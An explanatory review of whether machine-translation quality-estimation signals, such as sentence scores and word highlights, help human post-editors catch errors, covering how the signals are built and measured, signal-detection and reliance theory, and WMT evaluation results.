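# Whether quality scores and error highlights help people correct machine output

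## What quality-estimation signals are and how their help is measured

Quality estimation (QE) is the automatic prediction of how good a machine output is, without a correct version to compare it with. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where the field developed, although speech transcripts, computer code and chatbot answers pose the same problem. The prediction reaches a person as a signal: a score, a colour, a label, a phrase expressing doubt, or marks on particular words. That person may be a translator who corrects the output instead of translating from scratch (post-editing), or someone who cannot read the output and has to decide whether to use it. Researchers test the accuracy of the predictions every year. They have studied much less often whether the signals help anyone, as Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *QE4PE*.

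Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"). The machine translation is badly wrong. Three versions of it follow, with bold marking the words an editor would have to replace.

| Version | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain | I don't speak Spanish! |
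| With a sentence score | I don't speak Spanish! (25%) |
| With highlighted words | **I** don't speak **Spanish**! |

The plain version is fluent English, so a reader who doesn't know Italian has no reason to doubt it without the score. On the scale that human raters use for such scores, 0% means broken, 33% flawed, 66% good and 100% perfect. The score of 25% is therefore a warning, but as a sentence-level signal it doesn't show where the fault is. Highlights, which are a word-level signal, show the location but don't supply the right words. Readers may also assume that everything unmarked has been checked and is correct, when it may not be. The evaluation campaign at EMNLP (2026), a conference on language processing, added a simpler form of quality estimation, the task of detecting segments that contain no error.

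### How the signals are made

Most signals depend at some point on human annotation. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure in which annotators highlight every faulty stretch of a translation as a minor or major error, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. In one example, a translated gardening sentence in which "chard" became the German word for lard and "collards" became cabbages scored 17%. An older procedure, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), also requires a category for each error, such as mistranslation or grammar, and needs trained professionals.

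A program can learn to imitate such marks. In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) trained one on about a million translations with human scores and on 176,000 examples with error marks, some of them synthetic. It reads the source and the translation, produces a score, and labels each fragment of a word as OK, minor, major or critical. Neighbouring faulty fragments merge into one highlight. To include the highlights in the score, the program starts from 25 points and subtracts 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 10 for each critical error. One major and one minor error leave 19/25, or 0.76, which the program averages with its direct estimates of quality.

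Quality signals can also come from the model that wrote the translation. It builds a sentence piece by piece, assigning a probability to each candidate for the next piece. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tests two simple measures of the model's uncertainty: surprisal, the negative logarithm of the chosen piece's probability, and entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many candidates. These measures need no human annotations, but they do require access to the model's internals. Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of error. When two synonyms fit equally well, each may get a probability near one half, and the signal may flag a correct word.

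Running the model repeatedly gives a related measure. In Monte Carlo dropout, researchers switch off a random part of the network, record the probabilities, and repeat this, say, ten times with a different part off each time. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) takes the mean and variance of the probabilities across runs. It also generates a whole translation in each run and measures how similar the translations are. The intuition, explained in *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021), is that a good translation should come out much the same each time.

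Finally, one can ask a large language model to find the errors. In *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT-4 three worked examples and instructions modelled on those for human annotators. With an early version of the prompt, a weaker GPT model flagged the word "Euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price, possibly because the Czech Republic does not use the euro. Every entrant in the error-marking task that Lavie and colleagues ran in 2025 used a language model. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) merged the output of three such models, and the combined output matched professional linguists at locating errors.

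How a quality prediction is displayed matters. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, started from a QE score between −1 and 1, which few doctors could interpret. They used 125 sentences judged by a bilingual physician to divide the scale into three verbal labels. Scores above 0.101 were labelled "consistent" with the source, and scores below 0.072 were labelled as preserving "only some" of the meaning. The middle label covered a range of only 0.029, so a change of 0.03 could move a sentence from the best label to the worst.

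Experimenters often include oracle highlights, which are based on human corrections, as a best case for comparison. In *QE4PE*, three translators corrected each text beforehand. Words that two of them changed became minor highlights, and words that all three changed became major ones. If even these highlights do not help, those from a more accurate program probably won't either.

### Measuring the signal

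Suppose a translation of 100 words contains 10 wrong ones, and a signal flags 8 words, of which 4 are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong, here 4 of 8, or 50%. Recall is the share of wrong words that the signal flags, here 4 of 10, or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.44. The editor sees four false flags, which mark correct words, and six errors are left unmarked. Accuracy is a poor guide here because this signal classifies 90 of the 100 words correctly, and so would a signal that flags nothing.

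A signal that marks more words, 17 in all, and catches 6 of the errors also has an F1 of 0.44, with eleven false flags and four missed errors. An editor of drug leaflets would presumably prefer this signal and an editor of hotel reviews the other, but their F1 is the same. F1 also doesn't distinguish among the worst signals. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that a signal that wrongly marks one character gets zero, and so does one that wrongly marks a long passage.

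Figures from different papers are rarely comparable because the scoring methods differ. Lavie and colleagues count characters and give half credit for the right place with the wrong severity, whereas Popov and colleagues match whole marked spans. The human marks used as the reference vary too. On the same English–German translations, Kocmi and colleagues got an average of 0.45 marked errors per segment from one group of annotators and 1.00 from a second group using the same procedure, while an earlier MQM campaign had produced 3.37. A highlight counted as a false alarm against the first group's marks may well be counted as correct against the MQM marks.

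A signal is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that 80% of the outputs marked 80% are right. Calibration applies only to signals that state a probability of being correct. The 25% on the Italian sentence is a grade, not a one-in-four chance that the translation is right. A well-calibrated signal isn't necessarily useful. If a system is right nine times in ten, a label of 90% on every output is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which outputs to check.

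Another measure, HTER, describes the translation itself. It is the number of edits needed to correct a translation, divided by the length of the corrected version. Turning "I don't speak Spanish" into "We don't speak Italian" takes two replacements in four words, an HTER of 0.5. Developers have long trained QE systems to predict HTER because it approximates how much work an editor will have to do. But it doesn't measure how serious an error is. A Dutch translation of a medical abstract in *QE4PE* lacks the word "geen" ("no") in the clause "no significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses". The omission reverses the finding, but correcting it takes only one edit in twelve words, an HTER of 0.08.

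### Measuring the help

Time is the easiest outcome to record. In *QE4PE*, Sarti and colleagues logged every keystroke and divided the number of characters in the source text by the time spent, leaving out pauses of more than five minutes. Measuring the share of errors caught requires a list of the errors in advance. To measure final quality, other translators mark and score the text before and after editing, and the difference between the scores is the improvement.

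When people cannot correct the output, studies measure their decisions to accept or reject it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Mehandru and colleagues asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient a Chinese machine translation of discharge instructions, and how confident they were on a scale of 1 to 5. The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, the average score over all sentences. Each decision's score is the confidence divided by 5, positive if the decision was right and negative if it was wrong.

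The measure can rise even when no decision changes. If a physician makes the right decision on two sentences and the wrong one on a third, each with a confidence of 3 out of 5, the score is (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6)/3, or 0.20. If a signal raises the confidence to 5 throughout, the same decisions score 0.33. The measure also combines over-reliance with under-reliance, which have very different consequences in a hospital. It therefore needs to be reported with raw accuracy, split by whether the translation was adequate.

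Then there is the user's opinion, usually agreement from 1 to 5 with statements such as that the highlights improved productivity.

A study can easily find a gain on one of these outcomes and none on another. A signal may help an editor find more errors but work no faster, or even more slowly, because checking flags takes time. An editor who skims unmarked text will work faster but may miss more errors. A label that makes people more trusting reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so the number of correct decisions may not change. Users' opinions of a signal can also differ from the other outcomes, because users notice every false flag but cannot know which errors they would have missed without the signal.

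Average quality scores are especially insensitive to rare, serious errors. The main task of *QE4PE* had 325 segments, in which the experimenters had inserted 13 errors. Suppose repairing one of these raises its segment's score by 60 points out of 100. If highlights lead editors to repair an additional fifth of the 13 errors, the average over the whole text rises by about half a point, which is too small for any panel of raters to detect.

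### Study designs

Those 13 were planted errors, which are serious errors that experimenters insert to see who catches them. The missing "geen" was one. In an Italian text the experimenters replaced alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme, with "protein kinase", and elsewhere they swapped numbers and corrupted acronyms. Planting errors lets experimenters control how many there are and give every participant the same unambiguous ones. But the translation model didn't choose the planted word and will often give it a low probability, so a signal built on the model's probabilities may flag it more readily than a mistake to which the model gave a high probability.

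The alternative is to collect real errors. Mehandru and colleagues chose sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. In one, Google Translate garbled the drug instructions and turned a diagnosis of epilepsy with breakthrough seizures into something like "seizure of seizure". Bilingual physicians rated the result life-threatening. A collection selected to be rich in such errors provides little evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use.

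A highlight can itself prompt an editor to change a word, so counting how often editors change highlighted words doesn't show whether the highlights help. Sarti and colleagues therefore compared the highlights with edits by translators who had seen none. Where these translators had changed the same words, the highlight had probably marked a real problem.

In a between-person design, each participant works with one version, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-person design, each participant works both with and without the signal, which removes differences between people but allows practice, fatigue and memory to affect the results. Mehandru and colleagues combined the two. All the physicians judged 28 sentences without help and then judged the same sentences again, 30 physicians with QE labels and 35 with a backtranslation, a machine translation of the Chinese back into English.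 Because the unaided round always came first, some of any improvement could come from judging the sentences a second time. Comparing the two groups helps to separate out that effect.

Differences between people are the main obstacle in studies of editing time. In *QE4PE*, a statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing times, but only 41% when the researchers removed the identity of the translator and the segment from it. To limit this problem, they used a preliminary task to group translators as fast, average or slow, and assigned one from each group to each version of the text in each language. They also had everyone edit some further text without highlights at the end. Each version still had only three translators per language.

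As an invented but plausible example, suppose translators' speeds have a standard deviation of 40% of the average, and highlights make people 10% faster. With three translators in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 40% × √(2/3), or 33%, over three times the effect. A study comparing separate groups would need about 250 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. If each translator instead works both with and without highlights, and the individual gains have a standard deviation of 15%, about twenty people are enough. Having each translator edit more text measures that person's speed more precisely but doesn't reduce the differences between people. A study with thousands of logged edits can therefore still be a comparison between two groups of three people, and a null result from it is compatible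 with a large gain or a large loss.

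## What theory predicts about when a signal helps

An editor finds some errors in machine output without help. If the editor doesn't ignore a signal, they give more attention to the text it flags and less to the rest, so they may find more errors in the flagged text and fewer elsewhere.

### The break-even point

Let d be the share of errors that an editor catches unaided, and r the signal's recall. With the signal on the screen, the editor catches a share f of the flagged errors and a share u of the unflagged ones. The total share caught is

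D = r·f + (1 − r)·u

and the signal improves detection only if D is greater than d. The break-even value of u is (d − r·f)/(1 − r).

Suppose r = 0.5, f = 0.9 and d = 0.6. Flagged errors contribute 0.45 to the total, so the signal helps only if unflagged errors contribute more than 0.15, which requires u to be above 0.3. Detection of unflagged errors could therefore fall by half, from 0.6 to 0.3, before the signal did any harm. The margin is much smaller for a weaker signal or a better editor. If r is only 0.2, u has to stay above 0.525. If r is 0.5 but the editor catches 80% of errors unaided, u has to stay above 0.7. If r·f exceeds d, the signal helps even an editor who never looks at unflagged text. With f = 0.9 and d = 0.6, this requires a recall of more than two-thirds.

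### The cost in time

Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 translated sentences are wrong and that the signal has 50% recall and 50% precision. It flags 50 wrong sentences and 50 correct ones. If the editor spends 20 seconds checking each false flag, the false flags add 1,000 seconds. If the editor also skims the 900 unflagged sentences and saves 3 seconds on each, that saves 2,700 seconds. The net saving is 1,700 seconds, or about 28 minutes.

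But skimming is what lowers u, and 50 of the 900 unflagged sentences are wrong. Without the signal this editor would catch 60 of the 100 errors. With f still at 0.9, the possible results include these:

| Treatment of unflagged sentences | u | Errors caught | Time compared with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads them as carefully as before | 0.6 | 75 | 17 minutes longer |
| Skims them | 0.3 | 60 | 28 minutes shorter |
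| Skims them and takes in less | 0.1 | 50 | 28 minutes shorter |

The careful editor catches fifteen more errors at a price of 17 minutes.

### Two kinds of mistake

A flag can also lead an editor to "correct" a sentence that was right. Signal detection theory covers both this mistake and the failure to notice a real error. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to people in cockpits and power plants who rely on automatic monitors to alert them to trouble. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people checking AI systems for wrong outputs.

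The theory assumes that every sentence gives its reader some impression of wrongness. Wrong sentences give a stronger impression on average, but the distributions for wrong and correct sentences overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ (unrelated to the unaided rate d), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reader intervenes when the impression is stronger than some cutoff. With a lower cutoff, the reader catches more errors but also spoils more correct sentences. Catching more errors while spoiling fewer correct sentences requires higher sensitivity.

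One can calculate d′ from behaviour as z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. An editor who catches 60% of errors and needlessly changes 2% of correct sentences has a d′ of 0.25 + 2.05, or 2.3. The best cutoff depends on how common errors are and on what each mistake costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula, which in words is

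β* = (share correct / share wrong) × (cost of a needless change / cost of a missed error)

The reader should intervene when a wrong sentence is at least β* times as likely as a correct one to give that impression. If one sentence in ten is wrong and a missed error is nine times as bad as a needless change, β* is 9 × 1/9, or 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formula to design tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. It defines over-reliance as a cutoff too lenient for the stakes.

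A flag changes the odds of an error, so a rational reader uses different cutoffs for flagged and unflagged sentences. Among the 1,000 sentences above, the odds of an error are 1 to 9 without the signal, 1 to 1 for a flagged sentence, and 1 to 17 for an unflagged one. The editor should therefore need a ninth of the usual evidence to act on a flagged sentence, but only about twice the usual evidence to act on an unflagged one. So a signal that misses half of the errors justifies some decline in u, but not much.

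An f of 0.9 also brings more unnecessary changes. The editor with a d′ of 2.3 can raise detection on flagged sentences from 60% to 90% by lowering the cutoff, but will then change 15% of the falsely flagged sentences instead of 2%. This increase is smaller if the flag makes the editor look harder, which would raise sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar mention an earlier experiment whose data suggest that people do this.

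They also computed the best that a person and a yes-or-no aid can achieve together, and found a good approximation:

combined d′ ≈ √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3·d′ₕ·d′ₐ)

where h stands for the human and a for the aid. The table gives their results for a person with a d′ of 1. The percentages are the share of right decisions when half of the items are wrong and both mistakes cost the same.

| Aid's d′ | Best combined d′ | Person alone | Aid alone | Together |
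|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 69% | 60% | 71% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 69% | 84% | 85% |

An editor and a signal together improve most on the better of the two when they are about equally good, and even then the gain is five points. In the 1,000-sentence example, the signal's d′ is about 1.6. Combining it with the editor's d′ of 2.3 gives 2.6, which would raise detection from 60% to about 71% with no increase in needless changes. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the editor gives the signal exactly the right weight and that the two draw on independent information.

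People seldom give an aid the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from earlier experiments that people trust worthless aids too much and good ones too little. Trusting a weak aid too much can make people perform worse than they would alone. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to judge whether rectangles came from a "long" or a "short" population, with a red or green light as the aid. Students with the hard task (d′ of 1) reached a d′ of 2.0 with the help of a light whose own d′ was 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the light. Students with the easy task (d′ of 2.3) reached only 2.1 with a weak light, which is below the level calculated for them alone. Some of that shortfall may come from misjudged lengths, because the researchers calculated the 2.3 from the rectangles instead of measuring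 it from the students' unaided answers.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning system, which means acting when it gives a warning, from reliance on it, which means not taking one's own precautions when it gives none. In the formula for D, compliance raises f and reliance lowers u.

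Compliance and reliance should depend on different properties of the signal. False flags should reduce compliance because they make a flag less believable, while missed errors should reduce reliance because they make the absence of a flag less believable. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this with sixty students, who looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures after seeing a red ("threat") or green ("no threat") cue. Raising the accuracy of the green cue from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on compliance with the red one, as the theory predicts, but with about fifteen students per condition this is weak evidence that no effect exists. Contrary to the theory, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students relaxed after a green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time but not when it was right only 75% of the time,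 although the green cue was equally accurate in both conditions.

False flags may thus protect people from the errors a signal misses, because people who have stopped believing the signal keep checking for themselves. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of road-hazard warnings, mentions a simulator experiment with this result. A signal that people have stopped believing has little effect, whether good or bad.

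Editors may well respond differently from these students, who learned after every picture whether they had been right. An editor recognizes most false flags immediately but may never hear about an error that was missed because it wasn't flagged. Editors therefore learn to doubt the flags but get much less reason to doubt the unflagged text. They may also find bad flags hard to ignore. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to warnings that carried no information, and found them hardest to ignore when they were integrated with the material to be judged, as highlights are with the text an editor reads.

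These problems get worse when errors are rare. Suppose that the translation system improves and only 10 of the 1,000 sentences are wrong, while the signal still flags half of the wrong sentences and 5.6% of the correct ones. It now produces 5 correct flags and 55 false ones. Precision has fallen from 50% to 8%, although the signal is no worse at distinguishing wrong sentences from correct ones, and editors spend 220 seconds on false flags for each correctly flagged error, up from 20. Meanwhile, the share of unflagged sentences that are correct has risen from 94% to 99.5%, so editors will rarely see an error in unflagged text even though the signal still misses half of all errors. Rare errors therefore weaken editors' compliance with flags and seem to justify their reliance on unflagged text, and both effects reduce D.

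### Errors that the signal and the reader both miss

The first calculation assumed that editors find flagged and unflagged errors equally easy to catch unaided. Suppose instead that the signal flags mostly obvious errors, so an unaided editor would catch 80% of the errors it flags and 40% of those it doesn't, which is still 60% overall. If f is 0.9 and the editor reads unflagged text as carefully as before, D is 0.45 + 0.20, or 0.65. If the signal instead flags the errors that editors find hard to catch, and the two percentages are swapped, D is 0.45 + 0.40, or 0.85. If flagged and unflagged errors are equally easy to catch, D is 0.75. The signal's recall, precision and F1 can be the same in all three cases.

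The signal that flags obvious errors is also the riskiest. The break-even value of u is still 0.3, but u now starts at 0.4, so a little skimming cancels the benefit. The 0.85 is probably too high, since an editor who sees a highlight on a fluent, plausible word may find nothing wrong with it and move on.

There is good reason to expect probability-based signals and people to miss some of the same errors. Such signals tend to miss wrong words to which the model gave a high probability. These words also tend to read smoothly, and people are bad at catching errors that do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects.

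*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, by Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, models computer-assisted cancer screening around the correlation between the reader's failures and the machine's, because a second check adds little safety if it fails on the same X-rays as the first. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) uses the same idea to explain why, among several tasks, people gained least from an AI's correct answers on one where its expertise was close to their own. By the same reasoning, a quality signal should be judged by its recall on the errors that unaided editors miss, rather than by its overall recall.

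### Calibrated confidence that fails to help

A confidence score is supposed to help people tell good output from bad, and Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, calculated how much that ability matters. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user, working alone, 60%. The user accepts half of the aid's advice, regardless of whether it is good, and solves only 40% of the remaining problems because considering the advice took time. Together they are right 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 55% of the time, less than either alone. Without the assumed loss of time, they would be right 65% of the time, still less than the 70% the user would get by accepting all the advice.

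If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the user and aid together reach 66% accuracy, which is no better than the aid alone. If the user accepts 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad, they reach 77% and are more accurate than the aid. Lehner and colleagues suggested building rules into the aid to identify doubtful advice, which is roughly what quality estimation does.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that calibration is not enough for this purpose. Readers also have their own view, based partly on things the signal doesn't take into account. In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a signal gives 200 clumsy translations a 60% chance of being right and 200 polished ones a 70% chance. A reader doubts half of each group.

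| Stated confidence | Right when the reader is doubtful | Right when the reader is confident | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (clumsy) | 55 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 60% |
| 70% (polished) | 45 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 70% |

The signal is perfectly calibrated, and the reader's confidence is informative too. But doubt about a polished sentence is more informative than doubt about a clumsy one, because it usually means the reader has noticed something in the source, whereas the clumsy sentence may only sound odd. The best policy is to accept every translation except the polished ones that the reader doubts, which gives 270 right decisions out of 400. A doubtful reader should therefore accept a clumsy translation marked 60% and reject a polished one marked 70%. A reader who always trusts higher scores more won't do that, and can make at most 260 right decisions.

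The proof shows that infinitely many such cases exist, but not that they are common, and the loss in this case is only ten decisions in 400. A related paper, *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), makes the general point that two parties may both be calibrated and still have no way of knowing which of them to defer to.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a signal human-aligned if the chance of being right never falls when the signal's confidence and the person's own confidence both rise or stay the same. With perfect alignment, there is always an optimal policy in which higher confidence means more trust. Calibrating the signal separately for each level of the person's confidence can achieve this. The doubtful reader would then see 55% on the clumsy sentences and 45% on the polished ones, and could accept anything above 50%. However, the system would need a measure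 of the reader's confidence before showing the score, which in post-editing would mean an extra question for every sentence.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's calibrated probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's probability aligned with players' confidence by biasing which cards the players saw. When their first guess was the less likely colour, players in the better-aligned groups switched at least 15 percentage points more often. But biasing the cards also changed what players knew. In a cleaner comparison, which kept the cards the same and recalibrated only the AI's probability to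 suit the players' confidence, the gain was about 2 points.

### What the models leave out

All these calculations treat the detection rates as fixed, but they change over a working day. MITRE's *The Watching*, a review of research on sustained attention, describes how radar operators in the Second World War detected far fewer signals as their watch went on, with the steepest decline when signals were rare. Fatigue lowers d, and with it the break-even value of u, so a tired editor may benefit from a signal that a rested editor doesn't need, although fatigue presumably lowers u as well.

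The formula for D also treats the quality of the signal and the behaviour of its user as independent. But complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, according to the research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Suppose developers raise a signal's recall from 0.5 to 0.6, and editors trust it more as a result, so u drops from 0.5 to 0.3. If f is 0.9, D falls from 0.70 to 0.66, which means editors miss more errors with the better signal.

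Learning could correct such mistakes if users found out about them. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how fast an ideal learner could discover the best way to use a confidence score. In general, the learner needs a separate rule for every combination of the score and their own confidence, which makes 400 rules if there are a hundred possible scores and four levels of their own confidence. If the score is aligned, the learner needs only four thresholds, one for each level. But the analysis assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision. A physician eventually gets the laboratory result, but an editor usually doesn't learn which accepted sentences were wrong, and a patient who can't read the translation is even less able to find out.

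Meyer and Kuchar also leave out incentives by assuming that the costs and benefits for the user are the same as for the whole system. A translator who earns a fixed rate per word loses unpaid time to every false flag, while the client bears most of the harm from a missed error. By the formula for β*, that translator's best cutoff is higher than the client would want, and skimming unflagged text may be a sensible response to the pay. Meyer and Kuchar leave out workload too. An editor might reasonably want a signal that makes the job less tiring, even if it doesn't help them catch more errors.

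## How accurate the signals are and how accurate they need to be

The calculations so far have assumed values for a signal's recall and precision. Every year, research teams compete at WMT, a machine translation conference, to predict how human raters will judge machine translations. Their results give an idea of how accurate real signals are.

### Scores for whole sentences

In the 2025 round, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 programs on 16 language pairs, using source texts that are hard to translate. About 20 systems translated each text. The researchers took these translations two at a time and checked whether a program agreed with a human rater about which was better or whether they were equally good.

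Two of the programs were controls. One reads only the translation, and the other reads only the source text. The source-only control gives every translation of a text the same score. It agreed with the raters on 19% of pairs, which must be the share that the raters considered equal. Random scores that never tie would get half of the remaining pairs right, or about 40% of the total.

| Program | What it reads | Agreement with raters |
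|---|---|---|
| chrF, which counts shared letter sequences | Translation and a human reference | 55% |
| GEMBA-v2, a prompted language model | Source and translation | 53% |
| Control | Translation only | 49% |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a score | Source and translation | 49% |
| UvA-MT, the probability a model gives the translation | Source and translation | 46% |
| Claude 4, asked for a score | Source and translation | 35% |

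Editors don't have a human reference translation, and GEMBA-v2 was the best of the programs that work without one. It beat random scores by 13 points, but the control that had no access to the source text beat them by 9. Much of the useful information in these scores may therefore be about fluency, which editors can judge for themselves. A score that mostly reflects fluency is least useful for a fluent mistranslation such as "I don't speak Spanish!"

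Claude 4 did worse than random scores, probably because it gave many translations the same round number. It was far better at ranking whole translation systems. Its agreement with the raters on those rankings was 83%, and GPT-4.1's was 85%. Averaging over many texts removes most of the noise in individual scores. This helps a company choose a translation system, but an editor has to decide about one sentence at a time.

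The main test also omits the comparison an editor needs. Lavie and colleagues compared different translations of the same text, but an editor has one translation of each sentence and wants to know which sentences to check.

A further test came closer to this by measuring how well the scores picked out catastrophic translations, which raters had scored below 10 out of 100. For each program, the researchers used the cutoff that gave the highest F1, which they could only find by knowing the answers, so the results are optimistic. In Serbian, where some systems had used the wrong alphabet, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 74% and a second human rater 86%. In Russian, GPT-4.1 got 15% and the second rater 13%, so the raters hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic. In Egyptian Arabic, every program got at least 76%, but a program could get about that by flagging every translation, because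 so many were catastrophic, often through being in the wrong dialect.

### Marks on individual errors

Programs did worse at marking the errors within a translation. GemSpanEval, a Google model trained on past human error marks, was the best of the main entries in 2025. Its average F1 was 13%, with a precision of 28% and a recall of 11%, although it had access to a human reference translation for most languages. A second human rater had an average F1 of 47%.

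The human average covers scores from 12% in Japanese to 93% in Maasai, with a median of about 34%. Many of the Maasai translations were entirely wrong, often because the system had hallucinated, producing text with no basis in the source. Raters marked the whole segment as an error, so they agreed with each other. The best program reached only 35% in Maasai, so even wholesale hallucination is hard for programs to detect in a language with little training data.

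Winning programs in the 2018 and 2020 rounds had an F1 of about 62%. The test has changed since then, so the drop to 13% doesn't mean that the technology got worse. Programs used to predict whether each word needed correcting, but now they have to predict the exact characters that a rater marked and the severity of the error.

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, objected to counting characters at all, because it gives long marks more weight than short ones even though each mark stands for one error. They paired each of a program's marks with at most one human mark, gave partial credit for partial overlap, and weighted every mark equally. They then rescored the 2025 results for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese and added some models of their own.

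| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 17% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 19% | 20% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| AIP (second entry) | 37% | 12% | 18% |
| AutoLQA-4.1 | 24% | 6% | 9% |

An editor using the best of these programs would see roughly five false flags for every correct one, and more than two-thirds of the errors would be unmarked.

The scoring method can even change which kind of mistake a program seems to make. When Lavie and colleagues counted characters, the main version of AIP had a precision of 5% to 8% on these two language pairs and a recall of 26% to 42%, so it seemed to flag too much. Perrella and colleagues gave it a precision of 35% and a recall of 10%, which suggests that it flags too little. Presumably a few very long marks dominated the character count. A developer who wanted few false flags would reject AIP based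 on the first figures but choose it based on the second.

Some evaluations calculate an F1 for each translation and then take the mean, which can also mislead. A translation with no errors and no marks counts as perfect, and in the test sets from 2022 to 2024 between 19% and 77% of the translations had no errors. A program can therefore score well by marking very little. AutoLQA-4.1, which found 6% of the errors, ranks last in the table but first of thirteen when F1 is averaged this way. Perrella and colleagues also found that deleting some of their models' marks at random raised the averaged F1.

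One comparison of programs with humans used older test sets in which three people had marked the errors in each translation. One person's marks served as the reference. On the 2022 English–German set, the other two people had F1 scores of 44% and 41%, and the best model scored 31%. On the 2023 Chinese–English set, the people scored 40% and 42%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the low agreement between people limits how much better they can look on this test.

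None of these tests involves a user, so a false flag counts the same whether an editor would dismiss it in two seconds or spend a minute checking it. A typing error that any editor would notice counts as much as a wrong dosage. The test texts were also difficult, so errors were probably more common than in everyday work, where the same program would have lower precision. To find out how accurate a signal has to be, researchers need to vary its accuracy and observe what people do.

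### The 80% threshold

In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) tested word highlights at four levels of accuracy with 16 professional translators and one translation student. Each participant corrected 32 segments of Wikipedia text machine-translated from English into German, eight at each level. The screen showed words in green if the signal rated them correct and in red if it rated them wrong. The signal's F1 scores at the four levels were 63.5%, 75%, 85% and 95%.

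The lowest level came from a real QE system, which was about as good as any at the time. To simulate the others, the researchers began with the correct labels and reversed some of them. They reversed more labels on the kinds of words that a real system gets wrong most often. In their analysis the real system had mislabelled 48% of nouns, for example, but only 3% of adverbs. They give this formula for the probability of reversing a label:

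P(reversal) = real system's error rate on that kind of word × (real system's F1 / target F1)

With the formula as printed and a real-system F1 of 63.5%, 41% of nouns would have the wrong label at the 75% level, 36% at the 85% level and 32% at the 95% level. Even a target of 100% would leave 30% of nouns mislabelled. Either the formula is a misprint, or the simulated signals were much less accurate than their stated levels and differed little from one another.

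After each segment, participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that the signal was helpful. The average rating rose with each level of accuracy, from 1.5 at the lowest to 3.25, 7 and then 8. Participants also worked faster with better signals, although they were not significantly faster at 95% than at 85%. Their finished translations were also closer to a reference translation when the signals were better. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that a signal needs an F1 of at least 80% to help.

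No participant saw a signal of 80%. The ratings pass the middle of the scale somewhere between 75% and 85%. The 80% figure is the midpoint of that range, but other values in it fit the data equally well.

A more serious problem is that nobody worked without a signal, a condition the researchers considered including but thought would make the study too complicated. Participants were faster at 95% than at 63.5%, which could mean that good signals save time, that bad ones waste it, or both. All four signals may have slowed people down, or all four may have helped. The ratings can't be used to settle this, because people have no way of knowing how fast they would have been without the colours.

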